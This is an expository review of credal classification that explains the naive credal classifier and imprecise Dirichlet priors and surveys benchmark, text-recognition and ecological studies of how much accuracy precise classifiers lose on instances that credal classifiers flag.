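# Do credal classifiers flag the instances that precise classifiers get wrong?

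## What does it mean for a classifier to return several classes?

A classifier assigns a case to one of a fixed list of classes based on the case's features. A spam filter, for example, takes the words of a message and returns "spam" or "not spam". A precise classifier always returns one class. A credal classifier uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and it returns several classes when those distributions disagree about which class is most probable.

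Since the 2000s, researchers who run both kinds of classifier on the same data have reported that the precise one is less accurate on the cases where the credal one returns several classes. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) calls this an important observation in credal classification. To judge whether credal classifiers reliably flag the cases that precise classifiers get wrong, we need to know how much accuracy the precise classifier loses on the flagged cases, whether its own probabilities would have flagged the same cases, and how many of its errors go unflagged.

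### Naive Bayes and the counts behind it

Most of the evidence concerns one precise classifier, naive Bayes, and its credal counterpart. Naive Bayes learns from a training set, a table of past cases with their feature values and their true classes. Given a new case (an instance, in the usual vocabulary) with feature values a₁ to aₖ, it computes for every class c the product

P(c) × P(a₁ | c) × … × P(aₖ | c)

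and returns the class with the largest product. Dividing each product by the sum of all of them turns the products into probabilities.

The classifier is "naive" because it treats the features as independent within each class. Among patients with influenza, it assumes that a cough makes a fever neither more nor less likely, which is rarely true. de Campos, Antonucci and Corani (2010), in *Classification with Imprecise Probability*, note that this assumption makes naive Bayes overconfident, so that it often gives the top class a probability close to 1, although it tends to rank the classes well enough to be accurate. The assumption also keeps the classifier simple, because every factor in the product comes from a count, such as the number of influenza patients in the training set who had a fever.

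Plain counts cause trouble when they are small. If no influenza patient in the training set had a rash, the raw frequency of rashes given influenza is 0, and that single factor reduces the whole product to 0, whatever the other symptoms. The common remedy, the Laplace estimator, adds 1 to every count before looking at the data. In Bayesian terms this amounts to a prior, a description of what one believes about the frequencies before seeing any cases. One can read a prior of this type as a handful of imaginary cases mixed in with the real ones. With s imaginary cases, of which a share t falls in a given category, a category seen n times in N real cases gets the estimate

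(n + st) / (N + s).

The Laplace estimator sets s equal to the number of categories and divides the imaginary cases evenly among them.

The imaginary cases hardly matter when there are ten thousand real ones, but they do matter when there are six. *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) discusses an example from the statistician Peter Walley, in which someone draws marbles from a closed bag and gets blue, green, blue, blue, green, red. If one counts three colours, the Laplace estimator gives the probability of red on a future draw as (1 + 1)/(6 + 3), or 22%. If one groups the same marbles as "red" and "other", it gives (1 + 1)/(6 + 2), or 25%, though neither the bag nor the draws have changed. A single symmetric prior also gives a probability without showing how much evidence supports it. With two colours, it gives each a probability of one half both before the first draw and after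 a hundred marbles of each have been drawn.

A difference of three percentage points matters little for one marble, but naive Bayes multiplies many such estimates. When several of them are based on only a few cases, the class with the largest product can change with the prior. An instance for which this happens is called prior-dependent. De Campos and colleagues point out that a classifier that uses only one prior cannot detect this, because it has no answer from another prior to compare with its own.

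### A set of priors in place of one

Walley proposed a way round the choice in 1996, the imprecise Dirichlet model. (The Dirichlet distribution is the standard form of prior for category frequencies; its parameters are the imaginary counts used above.) The model fixes the number s of imaginary cases and keeps every possible way of dividing them among the categories. The estimate for a category seen n times in N then becomes an interval:

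from n / (N + s) to (n + s) / (N + s).

The interval's lower end is the probability if all the imaginary cases fall in other categories, and its upper end is the probability if they all fall in this one. Before any data, the interval runs from 0 to 1, which is as close to ignorance as a model can start and still learn. After Walley's six draws, with s = 1, the probability of red lies between 1/7 and 2/7, or 14% and 29%, however the other colours are divided up. In a larger sample from De Campos and colleagues, 43 of 100 marbles drawn are blue, so the probability of blue lies between 43/101 and 44/101, a gap of about one percentage point.

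The width of the interval is s/(N + s). Bernard describes s as the number of observations needed to halve the initial imprecision, so with s = 2, two observations reduce the width from 1 to one half. A very small s gives nearly the raw frequencies, which overconfidently assign zero probability to anything unobserved, while a model with a very large s learns very little from the data. Walley suggested 1 or 2, and Bernard also argues for at least 1 because the interval for the next observation then agrees with the limits from a frequentist analysis. The choice is still a convention. A larger s widens every interval and tends to make a credal classifier return several classes for more instances, so any finding about those instances holds for a particular s.

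### Credal sets and dominance

A credal set is a set of probability distributions treated as equally admissible. The imprecise Dirichlet model supplies a credal set of priors, and applying Bayes' rule to each prior produces a credal set of posteriors, the distributions updated on the data. A precise classifier has one posterior and picks the class with the highest probability. A credal classifier has many posteriors, so it needs another rule, usually dominance. One class dominates another if it is more probable under every distribution in the set. The classifier compares the classes pair by pair, drops each class that another class dominates, and returns the rest.

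A prediction is determinate if it contains one class and indeterminate if it contains several. An instance with an indeterminate prediction is called flagged. When two classes appear together in an indeterminate prediction, the model lacks the information to rank them, because one is more probable under some admissible distributions and the other is more probable under others. The two classes need not be equally probable.

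Corani and Zaffalon (2008), in *Learning Reliable Classifiers From Small or Incomplete Data Sets*, describe the rule simply for two classes. The posterior probability of the first class ranges over an interval. The classifier returns the first class if the whole interval lies above one half, the second if it lies below, and both if it contains one half. Suppose the probability runs from 55% to 70% for one patient and from 45% to 80% for another. The two intervals have the same midpoint, but only the second patient gets two classes. The intervals differ in width because the training set contains many cases resembling some patients and very few resembling others. The classifier can therefore flag an instance because the classes are nearly tied or because relevant data are scarce, and much of the later argument depends on how well these two causes can be distinguished.

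With three or more classes, a second reasonable rule, called E-admissibility, returns every class that is most probable under at least one distribution in the credal set. The pairwise rule, called maximality, can return more classes, because a class may be undominated without being most probable under any distribution. Both rules flag the same instances, though, because, as Detavernier and De Bock explain, one class dominates all the others exactly when it is most probable under every distribution in the set. The flagged instances are therefore those whose most probable class changes within the credal set. If the set comes only from a choice of priors, these are the prior-dependent instances.

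### The naive credal classifier

Marco Zaffalon extended the naive Bayes classifier to credal sets in *A Credal Approach to Naive Classification* (1999) and derived exact procedures for computing its predictions. His *Statistical inference of the naive credal classifier* (2001) showed how to learn the classifier from data with Walley's model, and the journal article *The naive credal classifier* followed in 2002. *Using Extreme Prior Probabilities on the Naive Credal Classifier* (Moral-García, Castellano and colleagues, 2021) describes Zaffalon's classifier as the first method for this kind of classification. In 2008, Corani and Zaffalon's version, NCC2, added a cautious treatment of missing values. Others have since built credal classifiers on decision trees and neural networks, and *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025) calls classification with credal sets "a lively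 field".

The naive credal classifier keeps the independence assumption of naive Bayes but replaces its single prior with a set of priors. These all have the same strength s but differ in how they distribute the imaginary cases over the classes and, within each class, over the values of each feature. To test whether class c′ dominates class c″, the classifier computes the smallest ratio of the probability of c′ to that of c″ over all priors in the set. If this minimum is above 1, c′ dominates c″.

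Part of this search is easy to do by hand. The least favourable prior puts none of the imaginary cases of class c′ on the feature values that the instance actually has, and puts all the imaginary cases of c″ on them. It also leaves nothing for any third class. What remains open is only how to divide the s imaginary cases between c′ and c″. Write t for the share that goes to c″, n(c) for the number of training cases in class c, and n(aⱼ, c) for the number of those that have the instance's value of feature j. For complete data with k features, the ratio is then

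[(n(c″) + st) / (n(c′) + s − st)]ᵏ⁻¹ × the product over all features j of n(aⱼ, c′) / (n(aⱼ, c″) + st).

Class c′ dominates c″ if the minimum of this expression, for t between 0 and 1, is greater than 1. Corani and Zaffalon prove that the expression is a convex function of t as long as none of the counts n(aⱼ, c′) is zero. It therefore has a single minimum, which a standard numerical routine finds quickly.

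The numerator uses the raw counts for c′, so if the instance has a feature value that never occurred with c′ in the training set, one factor is 0 and so is the whole expression. **A class with a zero count for an observed feature value therefore cannot dominate any other class**, however strongly the other features favour it. De Campos and colleagues call this the feature problem. They describe a similar problem with classes that have no training cases. The most favourable prior gives every observed feature value a probability of 1 under such a class, so the class often remains in the output. Both effects come from the most extreme priors in the set and can make the credal classifier flag instances that naive Bayes classifies without difficulty.

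### An example with two classes

Take two classes with 10 training cases each, and three features that have two possible values each. The instance to classify shows one value of each feature, and the training set contains these counts:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training cases | 10 | 10 |
| Cases with the observed value of feature 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Cases with the observed value of feature 2 | 9 | 1 |
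| Cases with the observed value of feature 3 | 0 | 1 |

Naive Bayes with the Laplace estimator adds 1 to each count. The two classes are equally frequent, so each has a prior probability of (10 + 1)/(20 + 2), or one half, and the priors cancel when the classes are compared. For class 1, the estimated probabilities of the three feature values are 10/12, 10/12 and 1/12, with a product of 100/1728. For class 2, each is 2/12, and the product is 8/1728. The odds are 100 to 8 in favor of class 1, so naive Bayes returns class 1 with a probability of 100/108, or 92.6%, which is apparently high confidence.

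Now the credal classifier, with s = 1. Does class 1 dominate class 2? Its count for the third feature is 0, so the lowest value of the ratio is 0, and it does not. Does class 2 dominate class 1? Here c′ is class 2 and c″ is class 1, and the expression becomes

[(10 + t) / (11 − t)]² × 1/(9 + t) × 1/(9 + t) × 1/t.

It falls as t rises from 0 to 1, approaching (11/10)² × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1 = 0.0121. This is below 1, so class 2 does not dominate class 1 either, and the classifier returns both. The probability of class 1 ranges from 0 to 98.8%, an interval with one half well inside it.

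Two priors from the set illustrate the disagreement. The first divides its one imaginary case evenly between the two classes, and within each class evenly between the two values of every feature, so it adds 0.25 to each feature count in the table. Class 1 then scores 9.25 × 9.25 × 0.25 = 21.4 and class 2 scores 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.95, which gives class 1 a probability of 91.6%. The second prior is the same except that, within class 1, it adds only 0.001 to the count for the observed value of feature 3 and the rest of that half case to the count for the other value. The score of class 1 drops to 0.086, and class 2 now has a probability of 95.8%. The data provide no evidence against the second prior, because they contain no case of class 1 with the observed value of feature 3.

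The credal classifier has reason to withhold a single answer here. Naive Bayes estimates the frequency of the third value within class 1 at 1 in 12, a figure that comes entirely from the imaginary cases. If we keep its other estimates, class 1 stays ahead as long as the true frequency is above 1 in 150. The chance of seeing ten cases without the value is about 42% if the frequency is 1 in 12, and ten such cases are what one would expect if it is 1 in 150 or 1 in 10,000. The training set therefore cannot settle whether the true frequency is above 1 in 150, and the 92.6% does not reflect this uncertainty.

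A single training case can also determine whether the credal classifier flags an instance. Suppose that one of the ten cases in class 1 had shown the third value, so that its counts were 9, 9 and 1. The probability from naive Bayes would rise only a little, to 96.2%. But the lowest ratio of class 1 to class 2 would jump from 0 to (11/10)² × 81/8, or 12.25, which passes the test by a wide margin, and the credal classifier would return class 1 alone. The real difficulty of the instance is unlikely to change so sharply.

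Moral-García and colleagues describe a simpler version of the classifier that gives every estimate its own s imaginary cases, instead of sharing s cases among them. To test whether c′ dominates c″, one multiplies the lower ends of the intervals for c′ and the upper ends for c″, and compares the two products. In the example, class 1 has a lower product of 0, so it cannot dominate. For the reverse comparison, leaving out a common factor, class 2 has a lower product of 10 × (1/11)³, or 0.0075, and class 1 has an upper product of 11 × (10/11) × (10/11) × (1/11), or 0.83. Class 2 therefore cannot dominate either, and the classifier again returns both classes. The simpler version allows more combinations of estimates, so it flags at least as many instances as the original. Moral-García and colleagues repeat a criticism that the naive credal classifier returns too many classes, and they propose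 a variant that often returns fewer. Which instances are flagged depends on the design of the credal set as well as on the data.

### Splitting the test set

Finding out whether the flagged instances are the ones that naive Bayes gets wrong takes an experiment. Corani and Zaffalon set out the procedure that later studies have largely followed. They split a data set with known classes into two halves, train naive Bayes and the naive credal classifier on one half, and use both to classify every instance in the other. They then group the test instances by whether the credal prediction is determinate or indeterminate, and measure the accuracy of naive Bayes in each group.

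*Determinacy* is the percentage of instances for which the credal classifier returns a single class. *Accuracy drop* is the precise classifier's accuracy on those instances minus its accuracy on the flagged ones, for which the credal classifier returns several classes. *Set-accuracy* is the percentage of flagged instances whose returned classes include the true one.

Suppose that a credal classifier returns one class for 900 of 1,000 test instances and flags the other 100 by returning several. Its determinacy is 90%. If naive Bayes gets 765 of the 900 unflagged instances right (85%) and 50 of the 100 flagged ones (50%), the accuracy drop is 35 percentage points. An ordinary evaluation would report only the overall accuracy, 81.5%, which mostly hides how poorly naive Bayes does on the flagged instances. Corani and Zaffalon make this point about their own results, where the drop averaged more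 than 30 points.

The accuracy drop is a fair comparison because it uses only the precise classifier's accuracy. A credal classifier that returns two classes has two chances of including the right one, so its set-accuracy is not comparable with ordinary accuracy. When there are only two classes, set-accuracy is 100% by definition, and a classifier that returned every class for every instance would score 100% on any data set and be useless. De Campos and colleagues ask whether 85% accuracy with two classes is better than 65% with one, and treat this as an open problem because the answer depends on how much worse a less specific prediction is for the user. The accuracy drop avoids that question. On the unflagged instances, the two classifiers almost always agree. They could differ, because the Laplace prior has more imaginary cases than the priors in the credal set and so lies outside it, but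 Corani and Zaffalon found that this happens negligibly often.

The drop in accuracy has its own weaknesses as a measure. When determinacy is high, the flagged group is small, so its accuracy varies a good deal from one run to the next, which is one reason to average over many runs. A drop would also appear if the credal classifier only picked out the instances to which naive Bayes already gives a low probability, and those probabilities alone would then give the same warning with less effort.

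A large drop also doesn't mean that the flag finds most of the errors. In the invented test, naive Bayes makes 185 mistakes, 135 on unflagged instances and 50 on flagged ones. It is more than three times as likely to misclassify a flagged instance as an unflagged one, but the share of errors caught, the fraction of all mistakes that fall on flagged instances, is only 27%. Someone who wants to know which predictions to distrust will care mostly about the drop. If a hospital plans to send only the flagged cases to a doctor, the 135 mistakes that nobody would look at matter at least as much.

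## How much accuracy do precise classifiers lose on flagged instances in benchmark data?

Corani and Zaffalon measured the drop on 18 benchmark data sets from the public UCI repository. On average, naive Bayes classified 83.2% of the unflagged instances correctly and 48.4% of the flagged ones. The credal classifier returned a single class for 91.1% of the instances and flagged the rest. Corani and Zaffalon report a drop of 33 percentage points in their text, but the averages in their results table give 34.8, and their figures for the individual data sets agree with the table.

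### The experiment on 18 data sets

The data sets cover tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, filtering spam and identifying types of glass. They have between 2 and 26 classes. None had missing values to begin with, so Corani and Zaffalon, who were also studying missing data, deleted each feature value with a probability of 5% in both the training half and the test half. The deletions were random, so the values were missing at random (MAR), meaning that a classifier can safely ignore how they went missing. Naive Bayes ignores it, and so does the version of the credal classifier considered here. Its indeterminacy therefore comes only from the set of priors, with s = 1. (A more cautious variant considers every value that a missing entry could have had, and it flags far more instances.)

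Corani and Zaffalon converted numerical features into categories using the whole data set, including the test half. This makes both classifiers look slightly better than they would in practice, but it matters little for a comparison between flagged and unflagged instances. It matters more that they divided each data set into halves only once, and the 100 repetitions deleted different values from the same two halves. The standard deviations they report therefore measure how much the results vary with the deletions, but not how much they would change with another training set.

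The table gives the results for each data set, in percent, with the standard deviation of the flagged accuracy in brackets.

| Data set (classes) | Determinacy | Accuracy, unflagged | Accuracy, flagged | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pendigits (10) | 96.3 | 89.5 | 26.7 (2.7) | 62.8 |
| spambase (2) | 99.5 | 89.4 | 31 (13.4) | 58.4 |
| letter (26) | 91.6 | 77.0 | 22.0 (1.2) | 55.0 |
| splice (3) | 97.2 | 96.4 | 49.5 (7.6) | 46.9 |
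| optdigits (10) | 95.2 | 93.5 | 46.9 (3.6) | 46.6 |
| segment (7) | 89.3 | 95.6 | 52.5 (3.9) | 43.1 |
| kr-kp (2) | 98.4 | 87.4 | 48 (10.2) | 39.4 |
| spect (2) | 90.8 | 79.3 | 44 (12.6) | 35.3 |
| monks3 (2) | 99.2 | 95.6 | 64 (25) | 31.6 |
| waveform (3) | 99.0 | 81.6 | 50.3 (7.6) | 31.3 |
| sonar (2) | 90.9 | 86.9 | 59 (14.3) | 27.9 |
| haberman (2) | 91.8 | 74.2 | 47 (10.9) | 27.2 |
| glass (6) | 52.1 | 80.4 | 53.6 (3.9) | 26.8 |
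| yeast (10) | 91.9 | 58.5 | 34.9 (6.7) | 23.6 |
| ecoli (8) | 84.2 | 88.5 | 66.6 (6.4) | 21.9 |
| monks1 (2) | 87.4 | 72.7 | 51.2 (5.8) | 21.5 |
| nursery (5) | 97.5 | 87.4 | 66.1 (5.3) | 21.3 |
| monks2 (2) | 86.6 | 63.4 | 54.6 (6.8) | 8.8 |

Naive Bayes is less accurate on the flagged instances in all 18 data sets, and the drop exceeds 20 points in 17 of them. The median drop is about 31 points, a little below the mean because a few data sets have very large drops.

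The exception is monks2, a two-class data set on which naive Bayes does badly on both flagged and unflagged instances. It gets only 63.4% of the unflagged instances right, so its accuracy can fall by only about 13 points before it is no better than random guessing. The same limit applies to the other two-class data sets, though their accuracy has more room to fall. In most of them, accuracy on the flagged instances is near 50%, so the size of the drop mostly reflects how well naive Bayes does on the unflagged ones. Accuracy can fall further when there are more classes, and the two lowest flagged accuracies, 22.0% and 26.7%, come from letter and pendigits.

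Determinacy varies much less, except on glass, where the credal classifier flags almost half of the test instances. Corani and Zaffalon attribute this to the small training set, about 100 cases spread over many classes, which gives the prior a lot of weight. A flag is a weaker signal on glass than on pendigits, because the classifier flags a much larger share of the instances and naive Bayes still gets more than half of the flagged ones right.

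Some of these figures rest on very few instances. The monks3 data set has 554 cases, so the test half has 277, and the credal classifier flags 0.8% of them, or about two per repetition. With so few, the flagged accuracy has a standard deviation of 25 points. Sonar, with 208 cases, yields nine or ten flagged instances per repetition, and haberman, with 306, yields about a dozen. Because the test half never changes, many of these are presumably the same instances each time, so 100 repetitions add less information than 100 independent test sets would. In monks2, monks3 and sonar, the drop is smaller than two standard deviations.

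Flagged accuracy has a standard deviation above 10 points on six data sets (haberman, kr-kp, monks3, sonar, spambase and spect), all with two classes. Excluding them barely changes the average drop in accuracy, which is 34.1 points over the other twelve.

Corani and Zaffalon also ran the test with a second pattern of deletion, which removed some values only from the training half and others only from the test half. With the same credal classifier, the averages changed little, and naive Bayes scored 83.5% on unflagged instances and 48.0% on flagged ones. The figures for some data sets are more reliable than others. Flagged accuracy was 22.0% on letter under both patterns and went from 26.7% to 25.7% on pendigits, but it fell from 59% to 46% on sonar and rose from 31% to 39% on spambase. Accuracy was lower on flagged instances in every data set under both patterns, so the evidence that there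 is a drop is much stronger than the evidence for its size in any one of the small data sets.

### Ensembles that relax the independence assumption

The drop could be a by-product of naive Bayes's assumption that features are independent given the class, which is rarely true. *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (Corani and Antonucci, 2012) tests two classifiers that relax this assumption. Both are based on AODE, an ensemble that averages the probabilities from one model per feature. Each model lets all the other features depend on its own feature as well as on the class.

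BMA-AODE uses Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gives to the true classes of the training cases. COMP-AODE uses the logarithms of these quantities instead, which spreads the weight more evenly.

The credal counterparts replace the single uniform prior over the models with a set of priors. Each model may have any prior probability of at least 0.01, provided the probabilities sum to one. The priors for the category frequencies, which produce all the indeterminacy in the naive credal classifier, stay fixed. They flag an instance if the most probable class depends on which model one favoured before seeing the data. This source of doubt differs from the one in the 18-data-set experiment, so a similar drop in accuracy would mean that the effect is fairly general.

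Corani and Antonucci used 40 UCI data sets, which had 57 to 12,960 cases and an average of 3.6 classes. They ran five-fold cross-validation ten times on each, dividing the data into five parts and testing on each part after training on the other four. Each case therefore served as a test instance ten times, with different training sets, so the results don't depend on a single split.

BMA-AODE's accuracy fell from 83% on unflagged instances to 52% on flagged ones, with 94% determinacy. COMP-AODE's fell from 82% to 47%, with 99% determinacy. A signed-rank test on the paired accuracies across data sets gave a p-value below 0.01 for both. The drops of 31 and 35 points are close to the one for naive Bayes.

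The 47% figure for COMP-AODE is an average over at most 22 of the 40 data sets, because its credal counterpart flagged nothing in the other 18. The number of flagged instances within a data set can also be small, since a 1% flag rate in a data set of 300 means three instances. BMA-AODE's credal counterpart flagged nothing in seven data sets.

The difference in determinacy follows from the way the prior enters the weights. Take ten features and therefore ten models. In BMA-AODE the prior multiplies the weight, and since a model's prior probability can range from 0.01 to 0.91, the choice of prior can change that factor 91-fold. In COMP-AODE, the unnormalised weight of model j is

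1 − (LLⱼ + log P(j)) / (LL₀ + log 0.01),

where P(j) is the model's prior probability, LLⱼ is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true training classes, and LL₀ is the same quantity for a model that ignores the features altogether. The weight is close to 0 for a model no better than that and close to 1 for a perfect one. With 1,000 training cases and two equally frequent classes, LL₀ is −693. Changing the prior probability from 0.01 to 0.90 changes its logarithm by 4.5, and so changes the weight by 4.5/698, or about 0.006. The prior barely matters, and very few instances depend on it.

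Corani, Antonucci and De Rosa point out in *Compression-based AODE Classifiers*, a conference paper on the second ensemble, that prior-dependence depends on the classifier as well as the instance, since one credal classifier may flag an instance that another does not. The two ensembles contain the same kind of models and classify the same data, yet one flags about six times as many instances as the other. The 48%, 52% and 47% above therefore describe three different groups of instances, and their similarity does not show that the three credal classifiers agree about which instances are hard.

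Another experiment concerns uncertainty about which features to use. In *Credal Model Averaging*, Corani and Zaffalon (2008) averaged over all 2ᴺ naive Bayes models that can be built from subsets of N features. Ordinary model averaging usually gives these models equal prior probability. The credal version lets the prior probability that a feature is relevant to the class vary between 0.00001 and 0.99999. Evidence for or against a feature must then outweigh prior odds of about 100,000 to 1 before the conclusion about its relevance stops depending on the prior. They report "a striking drop" in the accuracy of ordinary model averaging on the flagged instances in each of the 31 UCI data sets.

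### Character recognition and damaged displays

The remaining experiments differ more from the original, because the precise classifiers are not variants of naive Bayes and the data do not come from the UCI repository. De Cooman, Hermans and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Irrelevance in Credal Nets*, corrupted the first two cantos of Dante's *Divine Comedy* to imitate the output of an unreliable scanner. The task was to recover each true character from the corrupted sequence up to that point.

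Their precise classifier was a hidden Markov model. It treats the text as a chain in which each true character depends only on the one before it, and each observed character depends only on the true character in the same position. The credal version replaces the probabilities in the chain with intervals from the imprecise Dirichlet model (s = 2). It also assumes a weaker form of independence than most credal models, which widens the intervals for the final probabilities and so tends to produce more flags.

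De Cooman and colleagues report whole counts, so their result is the easiest to check. The precise model recovered 7,275 of 7,743 characters (93.96%). The credal model returned a single character for 7,369 of them, and the precise model was right on 7,032 of these (95.43%). On the 374 flagged characters, it was right 243 times (64.97%), a drop of 30.5 points. The sampling error on the lower figure is about 2.5 points if the characters are treated as independent, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the drop.

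Still, 65% is much higher than the averages in the other experiments. With 21 possible characters, a classifier that gets about two out of three right is using a good deal of information. The precise model is about eight times as likely to get a flagged character wrong as an unflagged one (35% against 4.6%), but its answer is still the best single guess.

Mattei, Antonucci and colleagues (2020), in *Tractable Inference in Credal Sentential Decision Diagrams*, simulated seven-segment digit displays, like those on a calculator. In each simulation, every segment that should be lit failed with a fixed probability, between 5% and 40%. The classifier was given the damaged digit and had to infer whether each segment should have been lit.

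The precise model here is a logic circuit with probabilities attached to its branches. The circuit encodes the rules of the task, such as which combinations of segments form a digit, and gives probability zero to anything that breaks them. Mattei and colleagues trained it on only 10 to 100 cases, so many of its probabilities were estimated from little data, and they built the credal version with s = 1. In their plots, the precise model's accuracy on unflagged segments stays close to 100% even when segments fail often. More noise mainly increases the number of flagged segments, and the model is less accurate on those. They found the same pattern for whole digits, where they flagged a prediction if the most probable combination of all seven segments changed within the credal set.

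This experiment complements the ones with real data. Mattei and colleagues generated the displays themselves, so the rules in the circuit are correct by construction, whereas the assumptions of naive Bayes are usually false. A drop in accuracy under these conditions suggests that small samples can cause such a drop even when the model is not badly wrong. However, reading a simulated display is a very simple task, with one known source of noise.

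### One research group behind most of the evidence

All of these experiments have at least one author from IDSIA, the artificial intelligence institute near Lugano where Corani, Zaffalon and Antonucci worked. Researchers from Ghent also worked on the character recognition experiments, and researchers from São Paulo on the display experiments. Thirteen of the 18 data sets in the naive Bayes experiment also appear, in some version, among the 40 that Corani and Antonucci used, and both studies converted numerical features into categories by the same method. Accuracy fell by similar amounts in the two studies, 35 points in one and 31 and 35 points in the other, but because of this overlap the agreement is weaker confirmation than two unrelated studies would provide.

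There is no particular reason to doubt the results. The UCI data are public, and Corani and Zaffalon released their software as open source, so anyone can repeat the main experiment. But because the studies share authors, the size of the drop in accuracy may depend on choices the group makes by habit, such as the value of s or the treatment of numerical features.

In *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Classification*, Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2025) form a credal set from the lowest and highest probabilities that several neural networks give to each class, then derive a single prediction from the set. They aim to improve uncertainty estimates, not to measure how often a precise classifier is right when a credal one returns several classes. Work of this kind supports the usefulness of credal sets in modern classifiers, but it does not replicate the drop in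 accuracy.

### Is the precise classifier guessing?

Corani and Zaffalon write that on some of the flagged instances in the spect data set, naive Bayes is "just guessing". An accuracy of 48% does not show that this is true in general, because 48% is about chance level with two classes but nearly five times chance level with ten.

A fair comparison also has to account for the classes that the credal classifier has already ruled out. If a returned set has m classes and includes the true one, someone who picks a class from it at random is right with probability 1/m. Over many instances, this guesser's accuracy is roughly the set-accuracy divided by the average number of classes returned. In the UCI experiment, for the data sets with more than two classes, the set-accuracy was 84.0%, and the returned sets had 2.6 classes on average, out of 8.8 possible ones. The guesser would therefore be right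 about 32% of the time, or 33% if we do the division separately for each data set and then average.

The next table compares this guesser with the precise classifiers, in percent. It lists the naive Bayes results for two-class data sets separately.

| Precise classifier and data | Accuracy, unflagged | Accuracy, flagged | Random pick from the returned classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, 8 two-class data sets | 81.1 | 49.9 | 50 |
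| Naive Bayes, 10 data sets with more classes | 84.8 | 46.9 | 33 |
| BMA-AODE, 40 data sets | 83 | 52 | 39 |
| COMP-AODE, 40 data sets | 82 | 47 | 47.5 |
| Hidden Markov model, Dante | 95.4 | 65.0 | 31.5 |

On two-class data sets, naive Bayes is right on 49.9% of the flagged instances on average, about the same as random guessing. Its accuracy on individual data sets ranges from 31% to 64%, but the extremes come from spambase and monks3, where the flagged groups are small and the standard deviations large. The most precise estimates are 51.2% on monks1 and 54.6% on monks2. COMP-AODE also does about as well as random guessing.

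**With more than two classes, naive Bayes is usually more accurate on flagged instances than a random pick from the returned set.** Its average advantage is 14 percentage points, but this varies widely. On ecoli, naive Bayes gets 66.6% of the flagged instances right, compared with about 24% for the random pick. On segment, the figures are 52.5% and 26%. The two are practically equal on letter and waveform. On pendigits, the random pick does better, getting about 33% right compared with 26.7% for naive Bayes.

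These estimates for the guesser are approximate, because dividing by the average set size tends to understate how often a random pick is right when set sizes vary. This error cannot explain the result for ecoli, though. Its returned sets have 3.8 classes on average, and a random pick would do best if every set had either two classes or all eight. Even then, it would be right at most 39% of the time.

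Naive Bayes probably has a large advantage over random guessing on ecoli because the returned sets include implausible classes. The training half has 168 cases for eight classes, so some classes may have very few cases, and the extreme priors can then keep those classes in the output. A random guess sometimes picks one of them, whereas naive Bayes avoids them. If so, the advantage is partly due to an overcautious credal classifier.

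The comparison can also separate two ways a precise classifier can be wrong on a flagged instance. The true class may be among the classes the credal classifier returns, with the precise classifier choosing a different one, or it may be missing from them. If it is missing, no prior in the credal classifier's set of priors would have produced the right answer.

For the Dante text, the returned set contained the true character for 350 of the 374 flagged instances. The precise model chose the true character in 243 of those 350 cases (69%), about twice as often as a random pick from the set would. Of its 131 errors on flagged instances, 107 occurred when the set contained the true character and 24 when it did not.

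On the letter data set, by contrast, the true letter is missing from 42.3% of the returned sets. Naive Bayes misclassifies 78% of the flagged instances, so in more than half of these errors the choice of prior made no difference. The credal classifier flagged those instances because the ranking of two or more letters depended on the prior, but all of those letters were wrong. The flag was still a useful warning about naive Bayes, but the returned set is a poor guide to the true letter on this data set.

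Returning two classes differs from returning one even where a precise classifier does no better than a random pick. Corani and Antonucci give the example of two doctors who must say whether patients are healthy or ill. One answers at random, and the other always says that it could be either. Suppose a set of m classes that contains the true one scores 1/m, the expected accuracy of picking a class from the set at random. Both doctors then average one half, but the first doctor's score varies between 0 and 1 from patient to patient, while the second's is always one half. A risk-averse hospital should therefore prefer the second doctor.

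To allow for this, Corani and Antonucci also used two scores that give a correct set of two classes 0.65 or 0.8 of a point instead of 0.5. On the flagged instances, the credal version of BMA-AODE generally scored 10% to 40% higher than the precise one, and the credal version of COMP-AODE 39% to 60% higher. Over all instances, the gains were only about 1% to 2% for BMA-AODE and generally under 1% for COMP-AODE, because the two versions give the same answer on unflagged instances.

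## Does the drop appear in ecological, environmental and medical data?

The clearest evidence from outside the benchmark collections comes from a study of marmot burrows in an Italian valley, where a precise classifier was right on more than 90% of the unflagged places and about 60% of the flagged ones. Because burrows are rare there, this drop is harder to interpret than the ones in the benchmark data. The main results on farming, land cover and dementia are consistent with the idea behind the flag, but they measure quantities other than the drop.

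### Marmot burrows in an Alpine valley

Corani and Mignatti (2014), in *Credal Model Averaging for classification*, tried to predict where Alpine marmots dig burrows. Mignatti and several collaborators had surveyed a valley in northern Italy in the summers of 2010 and 2011. They divided the area into 9,429 cells of 10 by 10 metres, of which 436 (4.6%) had burrows. The covariates describe the terrain: altitude, slope, curvature, the share of ground without vegetation, and two numbers for the direction the slope faces ("northitude" and "eastitude"). Because marmots use a large territory, each covariate is averaged over a two-hectare circle around the cell.

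The precise classifier averages logistic regression models. A logistic regression multiplies each covariate by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, here the probability of a burrow. Since a model can include or leave out each of the six covariates, there are 2⁶, or 64, possible models. The weights in Bayesian model averaging depend partly on a prior, under which a model with j covariates has the probability

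θʲ × (1 − θ)⁶⁻ʲ,

where θ is the prior probability that any given covariate belongs in the model. Ordinary averaging often sets θ to one half, which makes all 64 models equally likely. The credal version keeps every θ from 0.05 to 0.95. It flags a cell if the probability of a burrow is above one half for some of these values and below one half for others.

Suppose only two models matter for a cell, and they differ by one covariate. The larger model gives a 70% probability of a burrow and the smaller one 30%. Changing θ from 0.5 to 0.95 multiplies the odds in favour of the larger model by 19, and changing it to 0.05 divides them by 19. If the data favour neither model, the larger one's weight can range from 5% to 95%, so the averaged probability ranges from 32% to 68% and the classifier returns both classes. If the data favour the larger model by 100 to 1, its weight never falls below 84%,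 so the averaged probability stays above 63% and the classifier returns only "burrow".

Corani and Mignatti measure a model's support with the Bayesian information criterion, which in effect divides the model's likelihood by √n for each coefficient, where n is the number of training cells. Adding a covariate that doesn't improve the fit therefore lowers the model's support by a factor of √n. With 30 training cells this factor is only about 5.5, so a prior that favours the covariate by 19 to 1 can keep it in the model. The data can reject a useless covariate under every prior in the set only when √n exceeds 19, which takes more than 361 cells.

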